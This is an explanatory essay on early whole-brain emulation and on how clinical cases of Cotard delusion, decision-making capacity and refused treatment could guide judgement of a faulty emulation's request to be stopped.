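# Cotard delusion, anosognosia and confabulation as guides to judging a damaged brain emulation's request to be stopped

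## Early brain emulations and requests to be stopped

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model that copies the structure and activity of a particular brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, two philosophers then at Oxford, set out a technical roadmap for the idea in 2008, and a small research field has worked on it since. Nobody has emulated a human brain. Any early attempt would probably contain faults, but a faulty copy may still be able to talk. It could say untrue things and believe them, and it could ask its operators to switch it off. Neurologists and psychiatrists already see patients in a similar position, such as those who say that they are dead, who deny an obvious paralysis, or who invent reasons for what they feel.

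### Scan, model, run

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) follows the 2008 roadmap in separating emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to give the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation has to produce them by running the same internal causal process at some chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the diarist's style but would probably make up a plausible answer if asked about a childhood event that the diary omits. An emulation would retrieve the memory from the copied network or report that there was none. But people with some kinds of brain damage also produce plausible inventions in place of memories, and a damaged emulation could do the same.

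Researchers emulate an animal's brain in three stages. While the animal is alive, they record the activity of as many neurons as they can. After it dies, they fix the brain chemically, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and image the sections, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from section to section, and people correct the tracing. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses. Finally, researchers turn the map into equations and run them on a computer, ideally with a simulated body attached.

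The simplest models in current use treat each neuron as a single voltage. Input pushes the voltage up or down, it leaks back towards its resting value, and when it crosses a threshold the neuron fires. A spike in one neuron then changes the input of the next by

$$\Delta g = s \times n \times 0.275\ \text{mV}$$

where $n$ is the number of synapses between the two neurons and $s$ is plus or minus one, depending on whether the first neuron excites or inhibits the second. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, use this rule, which they took from a fly-brain model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. The scan supplies $n$. Software guesses $s$ from the appearance of the synapses in the images. The constant 0.275 is the one number that Shiu's group tuned, and it is the same for every connection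 in the brain.

### Where the work stands in late 2026

Most of the recent results concern the fruit fly. Minnick and colleagues built a network of 172,433 units from the brain and nerve cord of one female fly and ran it inside a simulated fly body, without fitting anything to the task. The model fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources spread over nine walled arenas. When they shuffled each neuron's partners but kept its number of connections, the figure fell to 18%, so the measured wiring matters. But its role is limited, because a hand-written rule turns the body towards or away from the odour, and the network determines only which of the two and how strongly.

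Eon Systems, the company where Shiu works, makes larger claims. According to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*, it presents its fly model as the first embodied whole-brain emulation with several behaviours, and it wants to emulate a mouse brain and then a human one. Hobbyists have since connected a newer map, of the male fly's nervous system, to video games and robots. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) reported that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run a full loop from the senses to movement. He also stated flatly that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the virtual fly brains are not conscious. Computing power is no longer the obstacle at this size, since *FPGAFly* (2026) describes a fly connectome of about 166,700 neurons running on a single chip. The obstacle is what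 the map leaves out, as Zanichelli and colleagues require diverse cell types even for a "minimal" emulation, and a model that gives every neuron the same parameters does not obviously qualify.

Mouse emulation is much further off. By the time of the 2025 report, the largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 of the brain's roughly 70 million neurons. Costs are falling fast. *Building Brains on a Computer*, a companion essay to the report published by Asimov Press, compares a 2023 estimate of up to 17 years and $7–21 billion for proofreading a mouse connectome with a possible path of about five years and $100 million. The human brain has 86 billion neurons, and the largest sample at synaptic resolution is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. People had fully proofread only 104 of the sample's roughly 16,000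 cells. Researchers have run simulations near human scale on large computer clusters, but these used simplified neurons and were tests of the hardware. *Building Brains on a Computer* estimates that the first human emulation will arrive within a few decades. The Allen Institute gives a similar figure, but the two are not independent, since one of the institute's scientists worked on the 2025 report.

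### Why the first human emulations would probably be faulty

Each term in the equation above can be wrong, and in the fly each of them is.

The count $n$ depends on the scan. In the map that Minnick and colleagues used, 4% of synapses join a neuron to itself, and the makers of the map expect most of these to be assignment errors. The same map contains about a fifth as many output synapses per Kenyon cell (the neurons in which the fly stores odour memories) as an earlier scan of another fly. Whole neurons can be missing too. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" if it has at least 90% of the neurons. The web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) requires 95%, which for a human would still allow more than four billion missing cells. How much the missing cells matter depends on which ones they are. The model fly navigated nearly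 as well after Minnick's group removed a random 20% of its neurons. After they removed the 1% with the most synapses, it hardly moved its legs and reached nothing.

The sign $s$ depends on chemistry, and electron microscopy records very little chemistry. One large neuron keeps the fly's odour memories sparse by inhibiting the Kenyon cells, but the software predicted the wrong transmitter for it, so in the model it excites them. Other signals have no term in the equation. In a living fly, an electrical junction helps pass the escape command to the jump muscle's motor neuron. The model lacks this junction, so the command does not get through. The model also lacks neuromodulators, the slower chemical signals that change how whole circuits respond. In humans, antidepressants and antipsychotics act mainly on signals of this kind, so an emulation without them, or with the wrong amount of them,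 would be wrong in the systems that govern mood.

Zanichelli and colleagues point out that a connectome alone leaves many of a model's constants undetermined, and that recordings of activity are often not enough to determine them. One fly model shows what a wrong value can do. An odour activates 5–10% of the Kenyon cells in a real fly, but in the model as first built it activated 68%, and 67% kept firing after the odour had gone because a loop of neurons earlier in the pathway kept itself active. Minnick and colleagues then trained model flies by giving a punishment signal together with an odour, and the flies learned to turn away from the odour. But flies given the punishment signal without the odour turned away just as reliably, with none of 20 reaching the source in either group. When one class of synapse in the loop was scaled down to 0.15 of its original strength, all the flies trained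 without the odour went to the source again, while the others still avoided it. Nobody watching a single fly turn away could have told whether it had learned to do so or was malfunctioning.

A brain also depends on its body. When Minnick's group replayed a successful fly's leg commands from a slightly different starting angle, with the senses disconnected, the body reached 2% of the sources, compared with 94% when the senses were working. A human brain depends on more than these senses. It constantly receives signals about the state of the body, such as heartbeat, breathing and hunger (interoception), and an emulation would have to do without them or receive imitations.

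Developers could reduce these risks by first learning to emulate small animals accurately. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with the nematode worm *C. elegans*, the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly, then using validated emulations of these animals to guide the much more expensive work on mammals.

Some faults would probably still go undetected. Animal research can reveal general rules for inferring a brain's function from its structure, but no one will have a recording of a whole human brain to check the emulation against, and mouse studies cannot show whether an emulation has false beliefs about itself.

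### What people would owe a flawed emulation

In an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg warned that flawed early scans might produce "brain-damaged emulations we have a duty to take care of". Because people will probably not agree on whether software can suffer, and there is no easy way to prove it, he thinks it safer to assume that an emulation has the same mental properties as the brain it copies. On that assumption, if people may not do something to a brain-damaged human, such as pulling the plug, they may not do it to the emulation either. In a passage that BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes, he imagines a large number of emulation "patients" who use up resources with no realistic chance of a cure. Those resources could be substantial, since the web edition of the 2025 report estimates that one human-scale simulation needs 1–3 petabytes of memory and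 about ten billion billion operations a second.

The assumption is easiest to accept for a good copy. With a bad one, it is less clear that anyone is there to suffer, although the precaution is meant for that sort of doubt. Sandberg's rule also forbids stopping an emulation only if people may not stop a human in the same state. Doctors sometimes end life-sustaining treatment, especially when a patient who understands the situation asks them to, so the rule does not settle what to do when an emulation asks to be stopped.

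Better engineering would not remove the difficulty, because even a perfect copy of a brain could become depressed or psychotic, as its original could have. Krzanowski and Krzanowski (2023), in *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?*, argue from three premises: all mental functions are functions of the brain, the human brain has a propensity for mental disorder, and an emulation by definition replicates the brain's functions. It follows that a faithful emulation has the same propensity. The argument is valid, but an early emulation without neuromodulators does not replicate all the brain's functions, so the conclusion does not strictly apply to it. Krzanowski and Krzanowski also mention a second source of disorder, the flaws that builders introduce, but do not develop the point. For early emulations, this second source is the more important one.

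### The request, and two questions about it

Sandberg hopes that a human emulation will help settle whether software can suffer, because researchers could ask it whether it is conscious and in pain. If it replied that it wanted them to switch it off, that would be a stop request, a term that also covers a patient's request to end treatment or to be allowed to die.

A request to be stopped raises two questions that people tend to treat as one. The first is how much authority the request has, meaning how far others should follow it because it expresses the speaker's own informed wish. The second is what evidence there is of distress, meaning anything that makes it more likely that the speaker is suffering, whether or not what the speaker says is true.

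An emulation might beg its operators to stop it because a fault in its visual system makes it believe it is trapped in a burning room. The request has very little authority, since the emulation wants to escape a fire that does not exist and might be glad to go on living once the flames had gone. The evidence of distress is still strong, because the emulation's terror does not depend on the fire being real, and the operators have an urgent reason to repair the fault or pause the run. Conversely, an emulation that agreed to run for a year and calmly asks its operators to stop it as agreed may be making a request of great authority while showing no sign of suffering.

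The emulation in the burning room is telling a sincere falsehood, which is a false statement that the speaker believes. It is also making a fault-generated statement, one that it would not have made without a specific malfunction. The two often go together, but either can occur alone. Healthy people often say false things in good faith, and a fault can cause someone to say something true. For example, some people feel a burning pain in an uninjured arm after a stroke. Their complaints of pain are true, although the damage causing it is in the brain. Showing that a fault caused a stop request therefore does not show that the emulation feels fine, or even that the request is mistaken, since someone in lasting pain from a stroke may have an intelligible wish to end treatment.

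Doctors usually approach the question of authority by asking whether the patient has decision-making capacity. They judge capacity for one choice at one time, so a person may be able to choose a meal but not to consent to surgery. The test has four parts. *Understanding* is the ability to take in the relevant facts, such as what the treatment does and what will happen without it. *Appreciation* is the ability to recognise that those facts apply to one's own situation. *Reasoning* is the ability to compare the options and their consequences in light of what one cares about. *Expressing a choice* is stating a decision and keeping to it long enough for others to act on it. A patient does not fail the test just by making an unwise decision. The emulation in the burning room could pass three parts of this test. It may know exactly what switching off involves, reason soundly from the fire to the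 wish to stop, and state that wish clearly and repeatedly. It fails on appreciation because it is wrong about its own situation, and a doctor who tested only its memory and logic would miss that.

Patients with brain damage are the nearest available comparison for a damaged emulation that asks to be stopped. Animals with known lesions cannot make requests, and healthy people who ask to die have no comparable fault. Language models can produce any sentence about themselves, but they were not made by copying the causal process that leads from a person's state to a person's words. A stroke patient has that process, though it is partly damaged. Doctors can often locate the damage on a brain scan, test what the patient still understands, and sometimes question the patient again after recovery. Families and courts have also had to decide how to respond to such patients' refusals and requests. The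 three syndromes closest to the problem are the Cotard delusion (the belief that one is dead or does not exist), anosognosia (unawareness or denial of one's own deficit) and confabulation (a false account given without intent to deceive).

The comparison is weakest in the kind of damage. A stroke destroys tissue in one region and leaves the rest largely intact. A wrong constant in an emulation could alter every synapse of a certain type throughout the brain, which is closer to the effect of a drug or poison. Operators could also correct the constant and run the emulation again from an earlier state.

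## Patients who say they are dead: the Cotard delusion

Some patients with the Cotard delusion believe that they have lost organs or other parts of the body, not that they are dead. The delusion is named after Jules Cotard, a French neurologist and psychiatrist. In 1880 he described a patient he called Mademoiselle X, whom he had observed for several years at a private asylum in Vanves, near Paris. She begged other people to end her existence and gave reasons for her request.

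### Mademoiselle X

*Del delirio hipocondríaco en una forma grave de la melancolía ansiosa*, a Spanish translation of Cotard's 1880 paper, reports that Mademoiselle X claimed to have no brain, nerves, chest, stomach or intestines, only the skin and bones of a "disorganised" body. Retellings often describe the body as decomposing. The French text in Cotard's collected papers, *Études sur les maladies cérébrales et mentales*, has *corps désorganisé*, which he marks as her own expression, and it fits a body that has lost its organs at least as well as a rotting one. She also said that she had no soul and that neither God nor the devil existed, although she had once firmly believed in both.

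Her other claims followed from her belief that her organs were missing. She said she did not need to eat and could not die a natural death, since she had nothing left that food could keep alive. She would exist forever unless somebody burned what was left of her. She constantly begged people to burn her and several times tried to burn herself.

So Mademoiselle X claimed that she could no longer die, not that she was dead, and the belief made her miserable. Cotard found the same complaint in the case notes of earlier doctors. One patient believed they had no blood and would live for ever, and begged to be cut to pieces. Others argued that they would have died long ago if they could, and that they were now neither alive nor dead. Cotard contrasted them with grandiose patients who were proud of being immortal, such as a man who thought that Napoleon had granted him immortality 26 years before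 he was born.

The order in which her symptoms appeared matters for judging her request. She fell ill in about 1872, or perhaps earlier, with a sort of cracking in her back that echoed in her head. From then on she was in anguish and sought help from priests and doctors. She believed that God had damned her, partly for making her first communion badly. She went to Vanves in 1874, at the age of 43, because she had tried to kill herself several times. After that she came to "understand the truth", as she put it, that her organs were gone, and she bit, scratched and hit the people around her to make them understand it too. Her wish to die therefore came before her belief that she had no organs. The belief changed the method she asked for from ordinary suicide to fire.

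By 1880 she was much less anxious, and she laughed, joked and mocked people. But she insisted as forcefully as ever that she had no brain or intestines, that food was a useless torment and that only fire could put an end to her. Anyone judging her suffering by what she said about her organs would have missed the change. Tests of physical pain would also have misled them. Cotard could push pins deep into her skin on most of her body without any sign that she felt it, though she felt ordinary touch. He found the same insensitivity in most patients of this kind, yet many of them moaned, repeated their complaints without stopping and implored others for help.

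Popular accounts often add that she starved to death. Fitzharris says so in *Disturbing Disorders* and dates her first visit to Cotard to 1880. The 1880 paper contradicts that date and mentions no death. Six years after her admission, she was alive and making jokes at other people's expense, though she may have starved later. The starvation story implies that her carers let her act on her belief that she didn't need food, but her complaint that eating was a torment suggests that they made her eat.

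### Larger groups of patients

Mademoiselle X is typical of Cotard's patients, but less so of the patients whom doctors now describe under his name. In *Delusions and attentional bias*, a doctoral thesis at Durham, Leafhead (1997) recorded the symptoms of the eight purest cases in a longer paper that Cotard published in 1882. Only one patient claimed to be dead, but all eight blamed themselves for imaginary crimes, felt guilty or thought they were damned. Leafhead also examined 17 later cases published in English. Thirteen of these patients claimed to be dead, and only five showed this kind of guilt or self-blame. Leafhead points out that the illness need not have changed, because once psychiatrists defined the delusion as the belief that one is dead, they were less likely to publish other cases under that name.

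The largest review, by German Berrios and Rogelio Luque in 1995, analysed 100 published cases. Secondary accounts of their figures vary. Flach, Varga and colleagues (2026), in *Case Report*, state that 89% of the patients had symptoms of depression, 86% had nihilistic delusions about the body and 69% had them about their own existence. Anxiety, guilt and suicidal behaviour were also common. Berrios and Luque sorted the patients into a group with psychotic depression, a "pure" group who had the delusions without depression, and a mixed group with anxiety, voices and suicidal behaviour. Doctors publish striking cases, so the percentages describe the literature better than patients on an ordinary ward. The review still shows that the delusion usually occurs in people with other signs of distress, and that it can occur without depression.

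Sahoo and Josephs, in *A Neuropsychiatric Analysis of the Cotard Delusion*, avoided some of this selection by searching the records of a single institution, the Mayo Clinic, from 1996 to 2016. They found 12 adults, aged 30 to 85. Four thought that they were dying, mostly because worms, bugs or a virus were destroying their bodies. The other eight believed that they had already died:

| Patient | What the patient believed | Illness | Treatment and result |
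|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 44 | Nobody could kill him, because he was not alive anyway | Bipolar disorder with hallucinations and self-injury | Behavioural therapy and five drugs; full recovery |
| Woman, 85 | She was not alive and her life "was a lie" | Depression | Eight sessions of electroconvulsive therapy and three drugs; symptoms gone within 21 days |
| Man, 74 | Someone had stabbed and killed him at his nursing home, and his bed was his casket | Psychosis or delirium, with an old stroke on the right side | An antipsychotic; symptoms gone in 10 days |
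| Man, 66 | He had died in hospital and risen again on Easter Sunday | Psychosis caused by steroids | Stopping the steroids; symptoms gone after 20 days |
| Man, 65 | He had died during surgery, as the fading light of the television proved | Seizures and confusion after the operation, and two days without sleep | An anti-seizure drug; symptoms gone in 4 days |
| Woman, 39 | Hospital staff had killed her with an overdose | Seizures and schizophrenia | Three drugs and therapy on the ward; symptoms gone after a month |
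| Man, 30 | He was in a world between the living and the dead | Frontal lobe dysfunction, with alcohol and cannabis misuse | Three drugs; improvement after a month |
| Woman, 39 | She was not alive, and held her breath because dead people do not breathe | A blood clot in a large vein of the brain | Two sedatives; symptoms gone in 22 days |

Of the 12 patients, 11 received treatment and all of them improved, though one, a man whose delusions began while he was taking the drug amantadine, improved only slightly. Sahoo and Josephs have no information on what happened to the untreated patient.

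These results are much better than Cotard's. He thought that anxious depression usually cleared up, but that the outlook was far worse once the patient began to deny having organs, and he knew of only three recoveries. Modern treatment explains part of the difference. In 1880, Cotard had neither antipsychotics nor electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors induce a brief seizure while the patient is under anaesthetic. His patients were also people in asylums who had been ill for years, while several of the Mayo patients had an acute physical illness or a bad reaction to a drug, and might have recovered without psychiatric treatment. Most of the others had several treatments at once, and there was no comparison group, so we cannot tell from the series which treatment worked.

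It is still strong evidence that the belief that one is dead can be temporary. In seven of the eight patients who thought they had died, the belief went away or weakened within about a month of treatment. If one of them had asked to be allowed to die in the first week and the doctors had agreed, they would have acted irreversibly on a belief that the patient would probably not have held a month later.

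Sahoo and Josephs also looked for a common site of damage. Of the 11 patients with available brain scans, seven had changes on the right side or on both sides. This agrees with earlier reports that link the delusion to the right hemisphere and the frontal lobes. But the changes ranged from large strokes to a few small spots of a kind also seen in people without delusions, and the other four scans were essentially normal.

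### The scan of Graham

An ordinary scan shows the brain's structure and can miss a fault in how it works, which is why one patient, a 48-year-old man known as Graham, has attracted a lot of attention. Gerrans (2022) recounts his case in *A vessel without a pilot*. Eight months after trying to electrocute himself, Graham told his doctor that his brain had died, that he no longer needed to eat or sleep, and that he was condemned to a half-life with a dead brain in a living body. He accepted that his mind must be alive, because he could see, hear, think, remember and talk. He could not explain how a mind could be alive when the brain was dead, but he was certain that his brain was dead. Drugs did little for him, and the delusion faded but later returned.

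Charland-Verville and colleagues (2013), in *Brain dead yet mind alive*, used positron emission tomography (PET) to measure metabolism across his brain at rest, and compared him with 39 healthy people of similar age. His metabolism was much lower across a large area of the frontal and temporal lobes. This area included much of the default mode network, a set of regions that is more active at rest and that some researchers think is important for the sense of self. The team concluded that the delusion reflected a profound disturbance of the regions behind "core consciousness" and the lasting sense of being someone.

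The British Psychological Society's digest of the study, *Scanning a brain that believes it is dead* (2013), lists several reasons for caution. Graham was depressed and was taking sedative, antidepressant and antipsychotic drugs, any of which might have lowered his metabolism. The researchers replied that neither depression nor these drugs normally lower it that much. That is a reasonable reply, but testing it would have required scanning depressed patients on similar drugs, and all 39 controls were healthy. The short published letter also did not make clear how long the scans lasted or what the participants had to do. One scan cannot show whether the low activity caused the belief or the reverse. The digest adds that experienced meditators also show reduced activity in the default mode network, but they report feeling calm and at one with the world.

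So the scan makes it plausible that something unusual was happening in Graham's brain, but does little to explain why he thought it was dead. It also can't be used to test for the delusion, because nobody knows how many people have similar brain activity without the delusion.

### How someone could come to believe it

Most explanations assume that the patient's experience has changed and that the delusion is a response to the change. Cotard held this view in 1880, having noticed that ordinary anxious patients complain that their heads feel empty and that they no longer love anyone, while deluded patients report that they have no brain and no soul. He took the delusions to be interpretations of the same sensations. According to Jules Falret's preface to the *Études*, Cotard later suspected that the patients had lost the ability to form mental images, but he soon decided instead that they had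 lost the energy behind movement and will.

In 1998 the neurologist V. S. Ramachandran and the science writer Sandra Blakeslee proposed that the delusion arises when brain damage or disease abolishes every emotional response to the world. On their account, the patient finds that nothing moves them any more and looks for an explanation. Being dead would explain it, since the dead do not respond to anything, so the idea "I am dead" comes to mind.

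The psychologist Andrew Young and his colleagues had already proposed a related account, in which the patient's mood affects how they explain a strange experience. As Leafhead describes it, familiar people and places seem strange and unreal to the patient and arouse little feeling. Depressed people tend to look for the cause of bad events in themselves, so a depressed patient concludes that he or she has changed, and has in fact died. Suspicious people tend to blame others, so a suspicious patient with the same experience concludes that other people have changed and that impostors have replaced relatives, which is the Capgras delusion. If this account is right, a patient whose mood shifts from depressed to suspicious may switch from one delusion to the other, and several published reports describe patients who had the two in succession. The Cotard delusion should also fade as the depression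 lifts, as it did in one of Young's patients.

Leafhead worked with Young but had several objections to the account. A patient who feels that "something in me has changed" need not conclude "I am dead". The patient could conclude that he or she had a brain tumour or bad eyesight, or only that it felt *as if* he or she were dead. The order of events is also uncertain, because a patient already convinced of being dead might well find the world strange as a result. The account also does not explain why the patient keeps the belief when everyone else finds it absurd. A further difficulty is that the 74-year-old man in the Mayo series who said he had been stabbed also thought that his wife was an impostor and an alien, and that somebody was sabotaging his food. He had both delusions at once, and his mood sounds more suspicious than depressed.

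People with depersonalisation feel detached from themselves, or unreal. One, quoted by Gerrans, described it as almost like having died without anyone having thought to mention it. Unlike patients with the Cotard delusion, they know that this is only how it feels. Billon (2016), in *Making Sense of the Cotard Syndrome*, argues that the two groups have much the same experience. Normally, people's thoughts and sensations seem to be their own, to be happening now and to be real. Billon thinks depersonalisation weakens all three impressions. If thoughts no longer seem to belong to anyone, "I do not exist" is a fairly direct description of the experience. If nothing seems to be happening now, so is the claim that time has stopped. On this view, patients with the Cotard delusion believe their experience, much as most people believe what they see, rather than forming the delusion to explain it.

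This avoids Leafhead's first objection, since the belief is now close to the experience. It does not explain why only some people who have the experience believe it. Leafhead doubted that there was a sharp line between "I feel as if I am dead" and "I am dead", because her own patients seemed to fall on both sides of it.

The two-factor account answers the question that Billon's description leaves open. It holds that the patient has an odd experience, which suggests the idea of being dead, and a separate fault in evaluating ideas, so the patient fails to reject one that others would dismiss at once. The main evidence that both factors are necessary is that people with depersonalisation have the odd experience but not the delusion. One research group in Mexico traces the odd experience to the insula, a region that helps the brain sense the state of the body, and the failure to reject the idea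 to the prefrontal cortex. Graham's case fits the account well, because he stated the evidence against his belief himself and went on believing.

The two-factor account is compatible with the others because it does not specify what the odd experience is, which could be lost emotion or depersonalisation. Its weak point is the evidence for the second factor, a fault in evaluating ideas. If the only sign of this fault is the delusion itself, then using the fault to explain the delusion is circular. Some researchers have found that deluded patients ask for less information before deciding and are more confident in their answers. This is independent evidence of a fault, but many people who jump to conclusions have no delusions.

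**Failure to regulate the body.** Gerrans agrees that the patient's experience has changed, but thinks that Billon and others have picked the wrong change. He starts from a theory of what the sense of self is for. The brain has to keep temperature, energy, sleep and much else within safe limits. It does this by predicting the state of the body, comparing the prediction with the body's signals (interoception), and acting to reduce the difference. It cannot manage thousands of processes one by one, so it treats all the signals as belonging to a single thing that persists over time. On his account, the feeling of being one lasting person is like the aeroplane icon on a pilot's screen. The pilot steers by moving the icon and has no direct access to the systems that keep the plane in the air.

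On this theory, only part of the model fails in depersonalisation. Under stress or after trauma, activity in the insula drops, bodily signals no longer turn into emotions, and the person feels detached. In the Cotard delusion, the failure begins at the lowest level, when the brain can no longer regulate basic functions such as sleep, appetite, arousal and movement. The errors spread upwards until the whole model breaks down. The patient still has experiences, but they no longer seem to be anybody's.

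Gerrans's main illustration is a 19-year-old man in Mexico City with brain inflammation, whom his doctors called Mr A. In the month before his admission he ate less, hardly slept and withdrew from other people. Then he complained that his tendons had dried up and his organs were torn apart, and later he insisted that he was dead, because he could no longer feel the blood flowing through his veins. Gerrans's theory predicts this sequence, in which the body goes wrong first and the belief comes later. But this kind of inflammation also affects emotion and reasoning, so the case is compatible with the other theories. Severe depression also disturbs sleep and appetite in very many people who never come to think they are dead. Gerrans would say that their regulation is disturbed but has not collapsed. That reply is hard to test without a measure of collapse that does not depend on the delusion.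 If he is right, his account matters more than the others for an emulation, which would have no body to regulate.

### Whether these patients feel nothing

Ramachandran and Blakeslee's proposal makes the clearest prediction, which is that people who say they are dead should have no emotions about the world. If that were true, it would affect how others should treat these patients, since someone who felt nothing would presumably not be suffering.

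Davies and Coltheart (2022), in *Cotard delusion, emotional experience and depersonalisation*, checked the prediction against published descriptions of people who had expressed the belief "I am dead", looking for any mention of their emotions. Many of the patients were anxious, afraid, guilty, distressed or worried, and some were euphoric. Davies and Coltheart concluded that a complete loss of emotional response cannot prompt the belief. They think that, in at least some cases, feelings of unreality about oneself or the world prompt it instead, a view close to Billon's.

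A defender of the older proposal could claim instead that patients lose only some of their emotional responses. Someone might feel nothing on seeing a familiar face and still be terrified, and the missing response to familiar things would be enough to suggest death. Case reports could not easily rule this out, since the doctors who wrote them were not measuring responses to particular things. But the cases do count against a complete loss, which is the version that would have implied that the patients do not suffer.

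Davies and Coltheart describe symptoms of depersonalisation as often present in the Cotard delusion, but of the reports on Leafhead's 17 English-language cases, one mentioned depersonalisation and five mentioned that the world seemed unreal. Psychiatrists may not have asked about depersonalisation, and Leafhead cites one who thought that clinicians generally underestimate it. Its frequency in the Cotard delusion will remain unknown until someone systematically asks a series of patients about it.

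Patients sometimes deny having any emotions. Mr A told his doctors, "I do not have feelings because I am dead". Taken literally, this is what Ramachandran and Blakeslee would expect. Yet before he reached hospital he had searched for sharp objects to cut his neck and forearms, and had tried several times to kill himself. He may have been desperate then and felt nothing later, or his statement about his feelings may have been as unreliable as his statement that his heart had stopped. In 1880 Cotard came across a related problem in some of his anxious patients, who complained that they were unable to suffer and were in anguish about it.

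### How far the words can be trusted

Someone who says "I am dead" and then tries to kill himself does not seem to believe what he says. This has led some writers to doubt that delusions are beliefs. Berrios, the psychiatrist who reviewed the 100 cases, has called them "empty speech acts" that look like beliefs. If he is right, the patient's statement is not a sincere falsehood, because it expresses no belief.

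Leafhead replies that people act on their delusions, sometimes with serious consequences. The Mayo patient with the blood clot held her breath because dead people do not breathe. Mademoiselle X tried to set herself on fire. Suicide attempts are also less contradictory than they look, because many of these patients do not use "dead" in the usual sense. They think they are trapped between life and death, or that their existence will not end by itself, so it makes sense that they try to escape. Mr A's case is harder to explain this way, since he claimed that he was plainly dead and among corpses. Some patients probably have a settled belief, while others have something more like a mood that they put into words, and a listener has to look at what the person does to tell which.

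Either way, Mademoiselle X resembled the emulation in the burning room. She was wrong to say she had no brain or intestines, but she was in anguish for years, and the people who looked after her could see that without believing what she said about her organs.

She asked for fire because she believed that nothing else could end her existence. This was untrue, so her request for fire had almost no authority. Her wish to die was older, dating from the years when she thought she was damned, and it arguably deserved more respect. Her anguish was real and had lasted for years, medicine in the 1870s had little to offer her, and a person might reasonably want to escape such a life whatever she believed about her soul. But the anguish eventually eased, although the delusion did not. Her belief that she was damned was also part of the same illness, and she thought her suffering was a punishment. It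 is unclear what she would have wanted if she had suffered as much without believing she deserved it.

The same difficulty occurs in other cases where the wish to die came before the delusion. Graham tried to kill himself before he decided that his brain was dead. Flach and colleagues describe an 88-year-old man who felt he was a burden to his family and took a large overdose of blood pressure and sleeping pills after an argument with his daughter. He survived, became confused, and then insisted that he was in the morgue and that even his bones were gone, because they had been cremated. He remembered the overdose but insisted that it had not killed him. He kept to this story even in his clearer moments. In both men, the suicidal wish cannot have come from the belief that they were dead. Correcting only that belief would not have removed the wish, and doctors would have had to judge it separately,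 as they would in any other depressed patient.

### What patients say afterwards

The best way to find out how much weight such a request deserves would be to ask the patient again after recovery. Few published accounts report doing this. Sahoo and Josephs list how long the symptoms took to resolve, but not what the patients later thought of the time when they believed they were dead.

The 88-year-old man is a partial exception. During two weeks of treatment with an antipsychotic, an antidepressant and psychotherapy, his score on a 60-point depression scale fell from 45 to 19, and the delusions disappeared. Two months later he called his suicide attempt a mistake and was planning to move to a nursing home. He is only one patient, and his remark was about the overdose, not the days when he thought he had been cremated. It also calls for caution because a month before the overdose that nearly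 killed him, he had taken a smaller one and the next day calmly and firmly denied any wish to die. His later remark is more credible, because his mood had improved and he was making plans, but his memory and speech were also getting worse by then.

His change of mind is consistent with the improvement in the Mayo patients and suggests that treatment can remove the wish as well as the belief. He did not describe what it had been like to think he was dead, and the only evidence of whether he was frightened at the time is his doctors' notes, which record a depressed mood, anxiety and tense behaviour.

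## Two patients who refused treatment while deluded

Patients with the Cotard delusion can put their lives at risk without ever asking to die. *"A ghost doesn't need insulin," Cotard's delusion leading to diabetic ketoacidosis* (Robertson and Dunn, 2023) describes a 19-year-old man with type 1 diabetes who believed he was already dead. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets the body use sugar, and have to inject it. Without enough insulin, the body breaks down fat instead and acids build up in the blood. The man arrived at hospital in this state, called diabetic ketoacidosis, which is fatal if untreated.

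### The man who thought he was a ghost

His doctors found that he had not been using his insulin properly and was severely underweight, with a body-mass index of about 15. They suspected that mental illness was the cause and called in the hospital's psychiatrists. He told them he had tried to kill himself at 16 and had succeeded, so he was now a ghost. He therefore could not quite believe that he still needed food, medicine or any other care, and he thought several days without food could not harm him. He also saw skeletons and ghosts, and overheard dead people talking.

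In other respects he seemed well able to discuss his treatment. He was calm and cooperative, his thinking was orderly, and he denied wanting to kill himself. His reasoning was sound given its starting premise, but he lacked appreciation. He may well have known that people with diabetes die without insulin, but he did not think he could die.

A psychiatrist outside the hospital had already diagnosed schizophrenia and prescribed an antipsychotic, which had made him much less disorganised and deluded. Once the hospital had controlled his ketoacidosis, he agreed to enter a psychiatric ward and left after a short stay. Robertson and Dunn attribute his neglect of insulin to the delusion. They do not report a formal assessment of his capacity or say whether he still thought he was a ghost when he left. He cooperated, so it seems nobody had to overrule him.

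His false belief that he was a ghost did not make everything else he said unreliable. He cried as he described continuing sexual abuse in his family, and his crying was evidence of distress.

### Re C

In the English case *Re C*, a patient and his psychiatrist disagreed, and the High Court had to decide between them. The patient, C, was 68 and had paranoid schizophrenia. Doctors had diagnosed it while he was in prison for stabbing a woman he had lived with, and he had then spent about thirty years in Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital. He had become calmer and more sociable there, but he still believed he was a great doctor.

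In September 1993 C developed gangrene in one foot. *The Right to Choose* (1994), a commentary in a Singapore law journal, reports that the surgeon thought C would die very soon without a below-knee amputation, and that lesser treatment gave him at most a 15% chance of survival. C said he would "rather die with two feet than live with one". The surgeon booked the operation anyway, hoping that C would change his mind, but later made clear that he would not operate without consent. C accepted antibiotics and a smaller operation to remove the dead tissue, and these worked. The hospital then refused to promise that it would never amputate, so C's solicitor applied for an injunction.

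When the judge heard the case at C's bedside, the immediate danger had passed. The surgeon said that the foot might go on healing or that the gangrene might return, possibly in a form that would threaten C's life. Amputation carried a 15% risk of death. The surgeon also said he had treated many patients who refused to lose a limb, and that C's state of mind did not seem unusual among them.

C's own psychiatrist was sure C could not make the decision. The judge gave her opinion less weight, partly because nobody had told her that the risk had fallen. He also thought her expectation that C would soon die had influenced her view of C's capacity. He preferred the evidence of an outside psychiatrist, who thought schizophrenia had reduced C's capacity but not enough to justify overriding his choice.

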